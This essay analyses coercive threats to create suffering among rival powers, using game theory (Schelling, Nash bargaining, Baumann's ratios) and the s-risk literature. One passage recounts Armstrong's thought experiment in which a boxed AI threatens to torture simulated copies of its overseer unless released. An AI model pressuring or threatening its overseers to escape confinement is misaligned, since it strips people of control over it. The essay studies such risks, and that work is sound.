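# Coercive threats to create suffering in a world of rival powers

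## What is the claim about threats in a world of rival powers?

A coercive threat is a commitment to make a target worse off than it would otherwise have been unless it concedes something. Some writers on the long-term future worry about threats to cause suffering. A state or a future AI system could threaten terrible harm to people, animals or simulated minds (minds that run on a computer and are assumed here to be able to suffer) because an opponent cares about them. Such a threat requires an opponent, and there are opponents in a world divided among rival powers but, it seems, not in a world under a single controller. Dividing power has the familiar benefit of making it unlikely that one cruel ruler ends up with everything, but if so, it also allows another very bad outcome, in which rivals threaten to cause suffering and sometimes do it.

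### Suffering risks

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of suffering on a cosmically significant scale. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *S-risks* (2017), which is based on a talk, defines "significant" relative to all the suffering we should expect in the future. Baumann's *A typology of s-risks* (2018) reserves the term "s-risk" for suffering several orders of magnitude greater than what exists now. He therefore does not count factory farming, even though farmers and slaughterhouses killed about 70 billion land animals in 2020, according to DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*.

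Baumann sorts these risks into three kinds by cause. Incidental risks arise when an agent pursues another goal and causes suffering as a by-product. Natural risks include the suffering of wild animals, if it were common on many planets. Agential risks arise when somebody causes harm on purpose. They include harm done out of sadism, hatred or revenge, and also threats, since a party to an escalating war might threaten a worst-case outcome to make the other side yield. DiGiovanni describes the same thing among AI systems, which might create something terrible as a tactic when they fail to reach a compromise, although none of them has it as a goal in itself.

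Both outcomes are therefore agential, but they differ in motive. A cruel controller wants the suffering, while a threatener would usually prefer to get the concession without carrying out the threat. Nobody knows how likely either outcome is. Baumann offers his scenarios as informed guesses. DiGiovanni counts the lack of direct evidence among the reasons to think s-risks very improbable, but adds that technological progress could give powerful agents far more capacity to cause suffering if they ever had the incentive. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, guesses that outcomes worse than extinction are much less likely than extinction.

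### One controller or several

In a multipolar world, several independent powers can resist and harm one another, and no authority stands above them. The opposite is a world with a unified controller, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named a "singleton". *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its existence or supremacy, from inside or outside, and control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

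Bostrom's definition of a singleton covers a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. A moral code could also produce a singleton without a government. If the code told its followers to favour one another, and they could monitor and enforce compliance, outsiders might find it in their interest to join, until everyone had. Bostrom would call the result a singleton if the code prescribed enough to coordinate world society as a whole. A world government with independent space colonies within reach would not be a singleton, because it would still have potential rivals.

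Bostrom thought a singleton more likely than not to emerge eventually, but he acknowledged the danger. If one state turns bad, other states can invade or intervene, some of its people can leave, and better-run societies can inspire reform or revolution. A singleton would have no outside societies to provide these remedies. This is the usual argument for keeping power divided, and it applies to cruelty as much as to incompetence. DiGiovanni argues that sadistic or psychopathic individuals who established stable rule could cause the suffering they desire indefinitely.

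### Threat, trade and retaliation

Baumann's undated essay *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives a simple example of a threat. Alice and Bob each have $10,000. Alice has a button that destroys all of Bob's money and costs her $500 to press, and she threatens to press it unless he sends her $1,000. If Bob pays, she ends up with $11,000 and he has $9,000. If he refuses and she presses it, she has $9,500 and he has nothing.

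Of those two outcomes, both Alice and Bob are better off if Bob pays, Alice by $1,500 and Bob by $9,000. Baumann observes that the payoffs have the same structure as bargaining over the gains from a trade. Alice is an extortionist because paying leaves Bob $1,000 worse off than if she left the button alone and each kept $10,000.

Baumann defines his terms relative to a "default option", roughly what each party would have done anyway. In trade, both parties change their actions and end up better off than under the default. In extortion, one party threatens to make the other worse off than under the default unless it gets resources, and it would usually gain nothing by carrying out the threat. Retaliation also hurts both sides, but it responds to an uncooperative or harmful act by the other party. If Bob had a button of his own and pressed it only after Alice had pressed hers, he would be retaliating.

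Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, make much the same distinction with a case closer to this report's subject. One party cares a great deal about the mistreatment of animals and the other does not. The second party can threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals, and spend whatever it extracts on things the first party does not value at all. Whether the target gives in or refuses, it will probably think the world is worse than if the threatener had never existed, which a willing partner in a trade would not think of the other partner.

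Baumann admits that the notion of a default is vague, and the definition he suggests (what you would do if you were just maximising your own utility) gives odd results. Under it, a law that punishes people who fail to help in an emergency counts as extortion, because a pure egoist would walk past by default. Yet most people gain from living under such a law, and one could just as well call it a trade. Baumann suspects that the distinction depends on whether a practice leaves the average agent better off than its absence would. This partly explains why people accept prosecution and condemn kidnapping, but it is less helpful when two powers disagree about what each was entitled to in the first place. If an upstream state cuts off a river, it may describe this as the end of a favour, while the state downstream, which has farmed with that water for a century, will describe it as a threat.

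Moorhouse and MacAskill note that legal systems penalise threats of violence and recognise duress, but so far have not drawn a line that excludes every threat that would destroy value. To them, this suggests that an objective line may be very hard to draw.

Baumann focuses on extortion for simplicity, but says he finds retaliatory threats comparably worrisome. A power that tortures simulated minds in reprisal hurts them as much as one that tortures them after a failed demand.

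### The argument in six steps

With the terms fixed, the argument is short. Beside each step stands the question on which it depends.

1. Dividing power makes it unlikely that one cruel agent controls everything. (*Do threats offset the worst cases that divided power removes?*)
2. Independent powers bargain, because none of them can simply give the others orders. (*Does the danger depend on how many powers there are?*)
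3. Bargaining rewards the ability to hurt what the other side cares about. (*How does a threat to cause suffering win concessions?* And, on the choice of victim, *Why would the victims be bystanders or simulated minds?*)
4. Some threateners carry out their threats. (*Why would a rational power carry out such a threat?* And *What does the record of real threats show?*)
5. A unified controller has no rival to threaten. (*Does the danger depend on how many powers there are?*)
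6. So dividing power adds a worst case of its own. (*Can threats be prevented or made harmless?*)

Someone could accept all six steps and still prefer a divided world, because the steps don't establish how likely threats are to be carried out, or how bad that would be compared with a cruel controller.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that threateners sometimes follow through. A threat that works moves resources from one party to another, which may be unjust and do great damage, but the mass suffering comes when the threatener carries it out. Carrying it out is puzzling because, once Bob has refused, pressing the button costs Alice $500 and brings her nothing. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) compares carrying out threats to going to war: the threatener uses up resources to cause harm and sometimes risks retaliation or legal action,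 so the parties could in principle have found an outcome that was better for both. Anyone who predicts that capable powers will carry out threats has to explain why they would miss that outcome.

The claim that a unified controller has no rival seems safer, and it is partly true by definition, because Bostrom defines a singleton as able to fend off challengers. But his definition covers only threats to the controller, not threats among its subjects. A singleton could contain a wide variety of agents with their own goals, as a liberal state does, and those agents could presumably extort one another unless something stopped them. Moorhouse and MacAskill are not sure that a legal system that reliably prevented such threats would be stable or acceptable to everyone, so their worry is not limited to anarchy. A controller may also have reason to terrorise the people it rules. DiGiovanni mentions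 dictators who punish rulebreakers disproportionately, partly to display power. A singleton therefore removes threats between sovereign powers, but whether it prevents threats among its subjects, or makes threats against them itself, depends on what kind of singleton it is.

Rival powers could also blur the contrast by adopting a code against threats and enforcing it on one another. A narrow code would leave the world multipolar and might make it much safer. If the code were broad enough to coordinate everything they did, the powers would become a singleton by Bostrom's definition, even without a single ruler. The six steps as stated compare only a cruel emperor with a free-for-all and leave out the many possible arrangements in between.

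### Where the parts come from

None of the authors named so far sets out all six steps. The argument combines parts that they developed for different purposes, so an objection to the whole is not necessarily an objection to any one part.

The contrast between one controller and many comes from Bostrom, who did not have threats of suffering in mind. His 2005 list of problems that a singleton might solve includes arms races, a wasteful race to colonise space, extreme inequality, and evolutionary pressures with dreadful results. The term "s-risk" appeared roughly a decade later. In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, Sotala and Gloor (2017) argued that a superintelligent AI could cause astronomical suffering and could also prevent it.

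Baumann then drew attention to threats. In posts from 2017 and 2018, he proposed surrogate goals, which an agent adopts so that threats will target them instead of its original goals. His 2018 typology listed threats among the agential risks. His essay on extortion explains how threats work in the most detail. There he considers whether a target would do better to split into many agents or to join with others, and he is unsure. He does not ask whether a world with one controller would be safer than a world with several.

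Clifton's research agenda, published in January 2020 for the Center on Long-Term Risk, considers how powerful actors with transformative AI might fail to cooperate, including through extortion and executed threats. Transformative AI here means AI that brings on a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Clifton wrote that, for avoiding such failures, a unipolar outcome is "prima facie preferable" to a distributed one, because a greater chance of a single dominant actor means a lower chance of conflict, "at least after that actor has achieved dominance". That qualification is important because rivals may have most reason to make threats just before one power wins. Bostrom had likewise warned that trying to create a singleton by force, against opponents with significant power, brings its own risks.

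In his next sentence, Clifton doubted that the matter was so simple. International relations scholars have argued since at least the 1960s about which distributions of power are safer, and he saw their disagreement as a reason for caution. He left open which distribution carries the least risk of catastrophic failures of cooperation, and he asked what policies could concentrate or spread AI capabilities without feeding an arms race. His initial remark is the closest this literature comes to endorsing the unified side, but it amounts to a first impression that he immediately questioned.

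Moorhouse and MacAskill come closer than anyone else to addressing both sides of the dilemma. They ask whether groups with different values could reach a very good future by trading with one another, and they list both threats and the concentration of power among the obstacles. They object to concentrated power mainly because a few powerful people are less likely to include someone with the correct moral view, rather than because they might be cruel. They also don't claim that a single controller would end threats. DiGiovanni describes cruel rulers and strategic harm between AI systems as separate mechanisms, but doesn't weigh one against the other. Knutsson (2025) raises the general form of the dilemma in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, where he considers several risks together partly because measures against one may increase another.

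Moorhouse and MacAskill call the extent of public writing on threats "very limited", partly because people are reluctant to spread their research widely when just learning about the topic can sometimes make threats more likely. They add that they have not looked into the issue much themselves, despite its importance. 80,000 Hours thinks that fewer than 50 people in the world work explicitly on reducing s-risks of any kind.

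This reticence is understandable, but it means outsiders can't tell whether specialists have privately examined an argument and found it sound, or whether nobody has examined it. (Baumann does list research on extortion among the preparations a potential target might make.) Most of the evidence that anyone can check therefore comes from two older and more open fields, the game theory of bargaining and the study of why states go to war. Clifton drew his models from the same fields.

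## How does a threat to cause suffering win concessions?

The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the first chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), separates two uses of military force. An army can seize a province and keep others out if it is stronger than its opponents. It can also hurt people. Schelling writes that "the power to hurt is bargaining power" because, although hurting people gains nothing directly, they will do a great deal to avoid pain, including things that nobody could physically force them to do.

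The threatener has to know what the adversary treasures. The adversary has to understand which behaviour will bring on the harm, and believe that complying will prevent it. Their interests also can't be completely opposed. If each side's greatest pleasure were the other's pain, Schelling observes, they would just hurt each other. Coercion can work when the threatener would get much more satisfaction from the concession than from the harm, and the target would rather concede than suffer the harm. A ruler known to enjoy torture would therefore have trouble extorting concessions, because his targets couldn't trust him to stop once they had complied.

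The threatener doesn't have to be the stronger party. Two countries can both hurt each other, even though at most one can defeat the other. Schelling thought geography and technology had long obscured this, because troops stood between the enemy and civilians, and an attacker usually had to win the war before it could inflict the most harm. Nuclear weapons removed that requirement, so rivals of equal strength can now threaten each other's populations from the start. Harm is also cheap. In the book's original preface, which the blog Isegoria reprinted in *The power to hurt is a kind of bargaining power* (2026), Schelling wrote that a country can destroy more with $20 billion of nuclear weapons than it can create with $20 billion of foreign investment.

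A successful threat is one that nobody has to carry out. Denmark came through the Second World War almost unharmed by European standards, yet the Danes submitted because of the threat of violence. In 1847 the United States took Mexico City with little brutality and traded it for everything it wanted from the war. It hardly needed to say what it could do to the city, because it had bombarded Vera Cruz into surrender earlier that year. Schelling regrets that a power often has to inflict some harm to show that it can inflict more.

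### One threat, move by move

Baumann's example of Alice and her $500 button reduces a threat to three moves. First, Alice either says nothing or demands $1,000 from Bob and threatens to destroy $10,000 of his if he refuses. If she makes the demand, Bob then pays or refuses. If he refuses, Alice either presses the button, which destroys his money, or doesn't.

Game theorists solve such a game by starting with the last move. Once Bob has refused, carrying out the threat would only cost Alice money, so she does nothing. Bob can work this out, so he refuses, and Alice has no reason to make the threat. A set of plans in which every move is the best one available from that point on is called a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Clifton's research agenda, as published in a series of posts by the Effective Altruism Foundation, notes that by this standard rational agents never carry out one-shot threats,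 because the threats are not credible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Applications for theories of coercion* treats the same point as a general difficulty in explaining how coercion by threat is possible.

Now suppose Alice can bind herself in advance. She connects the button to a timer that will press it unless $1,000 arrives by noon, and Bob can inspect the wiring. He can keep $9,000 or nothing, so he pays. The button stays unpressed with or without the timer, but with it Bob loses $1,000.

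### When a threat is worth making

Real threateners usually fall somewhere between these cases, and the target is unsure whether they mean it. Baumann's post *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* offers three ratios for such situations. The payoffs are *a* if the target gives in, *b* if nothing happens, and *c* if the threatener carries out the threat, with subscript 1 for the threatener and 2 for the target.

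- *r₁* = (*a₁* − *b₁*) / (*b₁* − *c₁*). This is what the threatener gains if the target pays, divided by what it loses by carrying out the threat. For Alice it is 1,000/500, or 2.
- *r₂* = (*b₂* − *a₂*) / (*a₂* − *c₂*). This is what paying costs the target, divided by how much worse the executed threat would be than paying. For Bob it is 1,000/9,000, or about 0.11.
- *t* = (*b₂* − *c₂*) / (*b₁* − *c₁*). This is the harm to the target divided by the cost to the threatener, here 10,000/500, or 20.

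Baumann expects extortion to work well only if *r₁* is above 1, *r₂* is below 1 and *t* is above 1. He presents these thresholds as heuristics and doesn't derive them, but the first two make sense in terms of odds. Suppose Alice will press the button if Bob refuses. She gains $1,000 if he pays and loses $500 if he doesn't, so the threat is worth making if the chance that he pays is better than one in three. An *r₁* above 1 means she comes out ahead on average even if he is as likely to refuse as to pay. Bob should pay if he thinks the chance that she will press is above 10%. An *r₂* below 1 means he should pay if he thinks she is as likely to press as not.

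Changing the numbers shows how the ratios pull against one another.

| Case | *r₁* | *r₂* | *t* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: Alice demands $1,000 | 2 | 0.11 | 20 |
| The button costs Alice $5,000 | 0.2 | 0.11 | 2 |
| Alice demands only $10 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 20 |
| Alice demands $9,000 | 18 | 9 | 20 |
| Bob has a counterthreat, Alice demands $1,000 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4.4 |
| Bob has a counterthreat, Alice demands $4,250 | 1.7 | 0.63 | 4.4 |

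As Baumann says, Bob might well pay $10 to protect $10,000, but Alice would be risking $500 to get that $10. If she demanded $9,000, she would have a lot to gain, but Bob would save almost nothing by paying. With the original button, all three conditions hold for any demand between $500 and $5,000.

In the counterthreat from Baumann's *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Bob gets his own button, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his, and he is certain to press it if she presses hers. This is equivalent to Bob having no button and Alice's button costing her $2,500 and him $11,000. (Baumann lets Bob's balance go below zero.) The threat ratio *t* drops from 20 to 4.4 (11,000/2,500). Alice now has five times as much to lose, so *r₁* drops from 2 to 0.4, and she would need to be more than 71% sure of Bob's surrender for a $1,000 demand to be worth the risk.

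She could also ask for more. At $4,250, all three of Baumann's conditions hold again, despite Bob's button. A counterthreat of this size therefore deters small demands but not all larger ones. Baumann leaves the case where the threatener freely chooses the size of the threat and the demand for further research. The mathematician John Nash had already given an answer for two parties who can bind themselves.

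### Bargaining with chosen threats

Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his earlier theory of bargaining to situations where threats can play a role. Kohlberg and Neyman (2021), in *Cooperative strategic games*, describe the model as having two stages. In the first, each player declares what it will do if negotiations break down. These declarations determine the disagreement point, which is the payoff each side gets if bargaining fails. In the second, the players cooperate to maximize their total payoff and split the gain over the disagreement point equally. The equal split applies in the simple case of transferable payoffs, where one player can pass value to the other as if it were money.

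Suppose two powers, A and B, have 100 units to divide. If both would get nothing without a deal, the disagreement point is (0, 0), and they split the units 50/50.

If A can impose a loss of 45 on B by taking a loss of 5 itself, the disagreement point, which is what each side gets if talks fail, becomes (−5, −45). Together they would have −50 without an agreement and 100 with one, so the surplus is 150. Each side gets half of that, 75, on top of its disagreement payoff, so A gets −5 + 75 = 70 and B gets −45 + 75 = 30. A gains 20 units from being able to impose the loss, even though it never does so.

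In general, if *S* is the total to be divided and the disagreement payoffs are *d*ₐ and *d*ᵦ, A receives

*S*/2 + (*d*ₐ − *d*ᵦ)/2

and B receives the rest. Only the difference between the disagreement payoffs matters. A therefore looks for the threat that makes this difference as large as possible, and B looks for the one that makes it as small as possible. A threat raises A's share whenever it would hurt B more than it would hurt A, which is Baumann's condition that *t* be greater than 1.

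The formula also gives the amount Alice should demand. Pressing her button would cost Bob $10,000 and her $500, so she gets half the difference, $4,750. If pressing it destroyed all her own money as well as his, she would get nothing. Baumann thought it intuitively plausible that extortion would fail in that case, though he saw no fundamental obstacle to it, and Nash's formula gives a reason why it would fail. Bob's counterthreat lowers the payment to half the difference between $11,000 and $2,500, or $4,250, which saves him only $500.

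That is much less protection than one would expect from the drop in *r₁* from 2 to 0.4. Baumann's ratio includes Alice's loss if Bob refuses and she has to follow through. In Nash's model she never expects that loss, because both sides know the threats are binding and they always reach a deal. Which account fits better depends on how certain the threatener can be that the target will yield, and I expect that certainty to be rare between rival powers.

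Kohlberg and Neyman give an example in which one player gets 1 and the other gets 5 if they compete. The first player could threaten to wreck everything, leaving both with 0. Ordinary equilibrium analysis would dismiss this threat, because the first player would lose its 1 by carrying it out. Nash's solution takes the threat into account and gives each player 3. If wrecking everything leaves the first player with −1 instead of 0, its share in Nash's solution falls to 2.5.

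Their earlier working paper, *Cooperative Strategic Games* (2017), applies a many-player version of the idea to officials who can block other people's business. If a large number of people need one regulator's approval to produce anything, the regulator's position is worth about 25% of their total output. If a baseless refusal would bring an expected punishment equal to half the lost output, that value falls to a quarter as much, about 6%. In both cases the value comes from the threat to refuse, which the regulator never has to carry out.

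Kalai and Kalai's *Cooperation in Two Person Games Revisited* reports that, for two players with full information and transferable payoffs, all the major solutions with variable threats coincide, including those of Harsanyi, Raiffa and Selten. In that setting, the 70/30 split therefore does not depend on Nash's particular idea of fairness. The assumptions about information and commitment are more open to doubt than the arithmetic.

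### Equal threats

Suppose B acquires the same weapon as A, and each can impose a loss of 45 on the other while losing 5 itself. If talks fail and both carry out their threats, each ends up with −50. The surplus over disagreement is now 200, and each side takes 100 of it, so the threats cancel out and the split returns to 50/50.

The two threats cancel only in the division of the 100 units. Schelling pointed out that opposing strengths can offset each other, but one side's grief does not reduce the other's. Before either power had the weapon, a breakdown left both with nothing, whereas now it leaves them with a combined loss of 100. The split would still be 50/50 if each could do the other a million units of harm, so an observer cannot tell from a fair and stable-looking settlement how much suffering would follow if it collapsed.

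In a 1934 speech that Schelling quotes, Winston Churchill argued that two powers equally able to inflict hideous injuries on each other would probably both refrain, though he admitted that he could not prove this in theory. Baumann similarly argues that, because both sides in the Cold War could retaliate, it would have made little sense for either to demand money by threatening a nuclear strike.

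In Nash's model, each side also has a reason to acquire the weapon. One of his axioms, restated in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), is that restricting a player's strategies cannot make the game more valuable to that player. An extra way of hurting the opponent therefore never reduces a power's share, at least if it costs nothing to acquire. If it costs 10 units to build, each power gets 50 when neither arms and 40 when both do. When only one arms, it gets 60 and its rival gets 30. Each power therefore does better by arming, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had armed. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it leaves both powers with a large capacity for harm and no bargaining advantage from it.

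### Concessions without executed threats

In Nash's model, neither side carries out its threat, because both know what failure to agree would bring, both can make binding agreements, and there is always a division that both prefer to failure. The model can explain why a power would prepare to cause terrible suffering and what it would gain, but not why the suffering would happen. The suffering has to result from something the model leaves out, such as a misjudgment of the other side's resolve or two incompatible commitments made at the same time.

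Economists have questioned the assumption of commitment. Houba and Bolt (1997), in *Strategic bargaining in the variable threat game*, analysed a version without it, in which the players bargain through alternating offers, and got different results. They could recover the original results only by adding assumptions, which they took to be implicit in the standard analysis. Abreu and Pearce, in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem when the players meet repeatedly and can sign contracts. Rival powers do meet repeatedly, but it is unclear whether they could enforce contracts with no authority above them.

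The loss of 45 measures how much B minds the outcome. If A threatens to torture people or simulated minds, their suffering is most of what makes the threat morally alarming, but it counts here only to the extent that B cares about them. If B didn't care about them at all, the threat would have no bargaining value, however much they suffered.

A target that cares a great deal about suffering can lose heavily even if the threatener never hurts anyone. Suppose B would lose 145 if A carried out its threat, and A would still lose 5. The disagreement point is (−5, −145), and the surplus is 250. A gets 120 and B gets −20, so B gives up the whole 100 units and another 20 that it already had. Without the threat, B would have received 50. Baumann adds that a target that gives in can lose more than the sum demanded, because giving in encourages others to make threats. If B had meant to spend those resources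 on relieving suffering, less suffering would be relieved, even though A never carried out its threat.

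## Why would the victims be bystanders or simulated minds?

In the bargaining models, the cause of the target's loss doesn't matter. Alice could hurt Bob as much by harming somebody he cares about as by destroying his money. Hostage-takers rely on this, as do governments that drive refugees towards a neighbour's border. The writers who worry about threats of suffering think future threateners might choose victims who have no part in the dispute, and possibly victims they create themselves.

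### Using somebody else's concern

In Moorhouse and MacAskill's Forethought essay, for example, Alice threatens to mistreat animals in order to coerce Bob, who cares about them. The animals have nothing that Alice wants. She can use them only because Bob minds their suffering more than she does.

An invented example shows how much depends on that gap. Suppose mistreating 1,000 animals would use up 10 units of Alice's resources, and Bob would give up a tenth of a unit to spare each animal, or 100 units in all. Under Nash's formula, the threat moves half the difference between the two losses, 45 units, from Bob to Alice. If Alice disliked the cruelty a little, so that each animal's suffering was as bad for her as losing 0.04 units, her total loss would be 50 units and she would gain only 25 units from the threat. If she minded as much as Bob does, carrying out the threat would mean a loss of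 110 units for her and 100 for him, so she would gain nothing by making it.

Two people who care equally about animals therefore can't extort each other this way. If one cares less than the other, only that person can use the threat. Bob can't threaten animals in return, because he would mind their suffering and Alice wouldn't. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that people with the correct moral view may be less likely to threaten others at all.

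The same gap also makes honest trade possible. If most people care little about digital beings, and improving those beings' lives takes few resources, the minority who do care can bargain for the improvement. In practice, it can be hard to tell whether someone is being rewarded for making things better or for not making them worse. A political party that doesn't care about carbon emissions might propose increasing them just to win concessions from a party that does, in exchange for dropping the proposal.

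Alice could threaten to stop funding an animal sanctuary instead of threatening to hurt animals. Moorhouse and MacAskill are less worried by threats to destroy things Bob values, or not to produce them. They think Alice can generally exert more leverage, for the same personal sacrifice, by threatening a specific harm than by threatening to destroy or withhold a compensating amount of good. This is an impression they don't argue for at length, but two points elsewhere in their essay support it. On many moral views bad things weigh more heavily than good ones, and some bad things may take far fewer resources to produce than any good that would make up for them.

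The loss a threatener can impose by withholding is also limited. If Alice was never going to fund a sanctuary, Bob loses nothing when she doesn't, whereas the harm she can threaten grows with her budget. Irreplaceable things, such as an ancient forest on Alice's land, are an exception. One advantage of withholding for a threatener today is that the law offers far fewer remedies against it.

Where the harm can happen also matters. To hurt a power that wants only to have as many paperclips as possible (a stock example in writing about AI), a rival has to get past its defences and destroy its paperclips. A power that minds suffering wherever it occurs is more exposed, because a rival can create new suffering without leaving its own territory.

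### What simulated minds would offer a threatener

Factory farms already cause animal suffering on a huge scale without advanced technology. Simulated minds are far more speculative. Nobody can yet run a human mind on a computer, and Bostrom and Shulman (2023) say only that some digital minds might be sentient or have some other claim to moral status. But if a future power could build minds that suffer, those minds would suit a threatener well.

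The power would create simulated victims on computers it already owned, so it wouldn't have to capture anyone. The blog Cold Takes describes digital people who could make sped-up or temporary copies of themselves, and who would experience whatever world they, or the controller of their virtual environment, wanted. The blog discusses copying and speed as sources of economic growth and better social science, but copying would also let a threatener multiply victims, and controlling their environment would let it decide what happened to them.

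*Digital Minds*, an essay on research questions, notes that a digital mind could conceivably pack many lifetimes into a few hours. It quotes Saad and Bradley (2022), who suggest that digital suffering "could quickly swamp" all the biological suffering in the planet's history. *Digital minds must be protected from torture* adds that somebody could optimise these minds to suffer more intensely than any biological organism can, though its author is unsure how a computer's speed relates to the speed of a mind running on it. The shakiest assumption is that all this would be cheap, since nobody knows what hardware a suffering mind would need.

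Rescue would be difficult as well. Soldiers can storm a building and free the hostages inside, but to free simulated minds they would have to find every computer that held a copy, and missing one would leave the threat intact. But hiding the victims also makes the threat harder to believe, because the target can't check that they exist. A threatener could claim to hold a million minds while running none. To be believed, it might have to let the target inspect the machines, which would reveal where to strike.

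### What the target would have to believe

A threat with simulated victims works only on a target who believes that such minds can suffer, that the threatener would create them, and that conceding would prevent the suffering. All three beliefs are harder to establish than they are with a human hostage.

Researchers disagree about whether such minds could suffer. A reading guide also called *Digital Minds* lists Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024), who see a realistic possibility that near-future AI systems could be conscious or robustly agentic. It also lists Dorsch and colleagues (2025), who would base any entitlement to care on whether an entity depends on constant exchange with its environment to rebuild its unstable parts. Living bodies do, but a program presumably doesn't, so a target who agreed with Dorsch and colleagues would have little reason to give in to the threat.

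Doubting that simulated minds can suffer doesn't necessarily protect a target from threats against them. Suppose Bob thinks there is a one in ten chance that they suffer, and his concern grows in proportion to the expected number of victims. The threatener can make up for his doubt by threatening ten times as many minds. Threatening more identical copies would fail if Bob held what *The ethics of copying conscious states and the many worlds* calls the "Ignore-Copies" view. On that view, running a painful experience a second time adds no pain, because the number of physical copies of an experience is not well defined. A threatener could presumably get around this by making each mind slightly different.

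The target also needs some assurance that giving in will end the threat. When kidnappers release a hostage, the family can see that they have kept their word. A threatener who deletes a simulated mind has not shown that there are no other copies, and can repeat the demand. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that superintelligence could make iron-clad contracts possible. They count this in favour of trade, but a binding promise to stop would be just as useful to an extortionist, whose targets would otherwise have little reason to give in.

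### Armstrong's AI in a box

Stuart Armstrong gave an early example of this kind of threat in a 2010 thought experiment. An AI is confined to a sealed computer and can communicate only by text with a man called Dave, who has the power to release it. When it fails to persuade him, it threatens to create several million perfect, conscious copies of him and torture each for a thousand subjective years unless he lets it out. At this point the threat depends on Dave's concern for other minds, though ones unusually like his own. The AI then adds that it will place the copies in exactly the situation Dave was in five minutes ago, and will torture them only if they decide not to release it. It asks Dave how certain he is that he is not one of the copies.

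With this addition, the threat could work even on someone who didn't care about simulated minds. If Dave thinks he is equally likely to be any of the people having his present experience, the odds are millions to one that he is a copy who will suffer if he refuses.

As a practical threat, the story has obvious weaknesses. The AI would have to reconstruct Dave's mind from a text conversation. Every million copies would have to live through a total of one billion years in the hour before Dave switched the AI off, which would require running almost nine trillion minds at human speed. The AI would also gain nothing by torturing copies of a man who had already refused. If it could predict Dave well enough to copy him, it could also predict whether the threat would work, so it would probably never threaten a Dave who always reached for the switch.

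Armstrong added a version in which Dave knows from the AI's design that it is trustworthy, which rules out a bluff by assumption. His example understates the danger from a rival power in one respect, because Dave can switch the AI off and a state usually can't do that to its rival.

### Would ordinary threats be enough?

*ASI Already Knows About Torture* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), a forum post that favors discussing these risks openly, questions whether anyone would choose simulated victims. It argues that the president of the United States would dismiss a threat to torture an astronomical number of simulated beings as crazy. A threat against an identifiable American who could affect the next election would get more attention. Even a philosopher who worries about simulated minds has a family and a career, and anyone willing to torture simulated minds would be willing to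 threaten those.

This is convincing for now, because few powerful people care about simulated minds and a conventional threat doesn't require the target to hold unusual beliefs. To show how obvious threats are as a tactic, the post also points out that people have threatened one another with eternal torment for millennia. That example partly weakens the one about the president, because many people who believed in the torment presumably took the threat seriously even though nobody could observe it, although they mostly feared it for themselves. The president's reaction may therefore depend on what people believe now. One reply to the post says that its arguments have some merit and that there are plausible counterarguments, but doesn't explain them.

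Threats to hurt animals require no future technology, yet they are rare. Many people care about animals and hurting animals is easy, but extortionists don't seem to target vegans as a group. This is probably because vegans are scattered and have little in common besides their concern for animals. They have no shared treasury and no leader who could make concessions on their behalf.

Somebody tried this kind of threat on a small scale. In early 2005 the website SaveToby.com showed pictures of a pet rabbit and announced that his owner would kill and eat him on 30 June unless readers sent $50,000. Snopes' *Donations To Save Rabbit* (2005) rated the threat false. The House Rabbit Society considers the site and its copycats most likely a hoax, and says that no rabbit appears to have died but that people evidently sent in thousands of dollars. That figure may well come from the owner, who claimed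 to have made thousands, according to the Irish Examiner's *Website demands cash to save bunny from pot*.

If people did send the money, the site reached scattered targets by letting them come to it, and it needed little more than some photographs to make its threat believable. *Save Toby*, an animal advocate's article in the Harvard Law Record, urged readers to go vegetarian instead of sending "extortion money", since thousands of equally deserving cows, pigs and chickens die for food every day. Someone who counts every animal equally would consider $50,000 a terrible price for saving one rabbit, and would yield only to a threat against enormous numbers. A future power might be able to make such a threat with simulated minds.

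Toby's owner may not even have broken the law. In *And Another*, a blog post about his law review article on the case, Sachs explains that extortion statutes generally don't prohibit threats to destroy one's own property. He proposed a new offence of "extortionate destruction", which would also protect historic buildings and paintings, though he admits he wrote the article partly tongue in cheek. A simulated mind on the threatener's own computer would presumably be in the same legal position as Toby unless legislators protected it, and rival powers with no authority above them could ignore such a law anyway.

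The most prominent proposal for deterrence between AI powers targets machinery rather than sentient beings. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which any state that makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The sabotage could range from covert cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres. A strike could still kill staff, but they are not the intended target, and the paper recommends building AI infrastructure far from population centres. The nuclear deterrence that inspired the proposal, by contrast, puts whole populations at risk.

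This supports the view that rivals can find less grotesque threats that take fewer resources. But sabotage suits a rival's demand that the other side abandon its project. It would stop or delay the project even if the other side never gave in, so in Schelling's terms it is closer to seizing a province than to hurting people. A power that wanted territory or a share of future resources would have to consider what else its rival would hate to lose.

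The objection would be weaker against a target that had strong and wide moral concerns, large resources and good defenses against ordinary harm. Such a target would have plenty to give, and a threatener could reach little else that it cared about. If nobody could get near a ruler's daughter, kidnapping her would be much harder, but tormenting simulated minds at home would be no harder than before. A threatener who somehow obtained a scan of the daughter's brain could even simulate her. This would create an identifiable victim whom the ruler would notice, provided that he regarded the copy as his child.

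No one knows whether future powers will have such concerns. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that moral views on a cosmic scale are very unusual today. They think enormous wealth, or reflection with superintelligent advisers, might turn people towards whichever of their aims can keep absorbing resources. But they add that some of those aims could be self-interested, and a power that cared only about itself would be as unmoved by simulated victims as the president.

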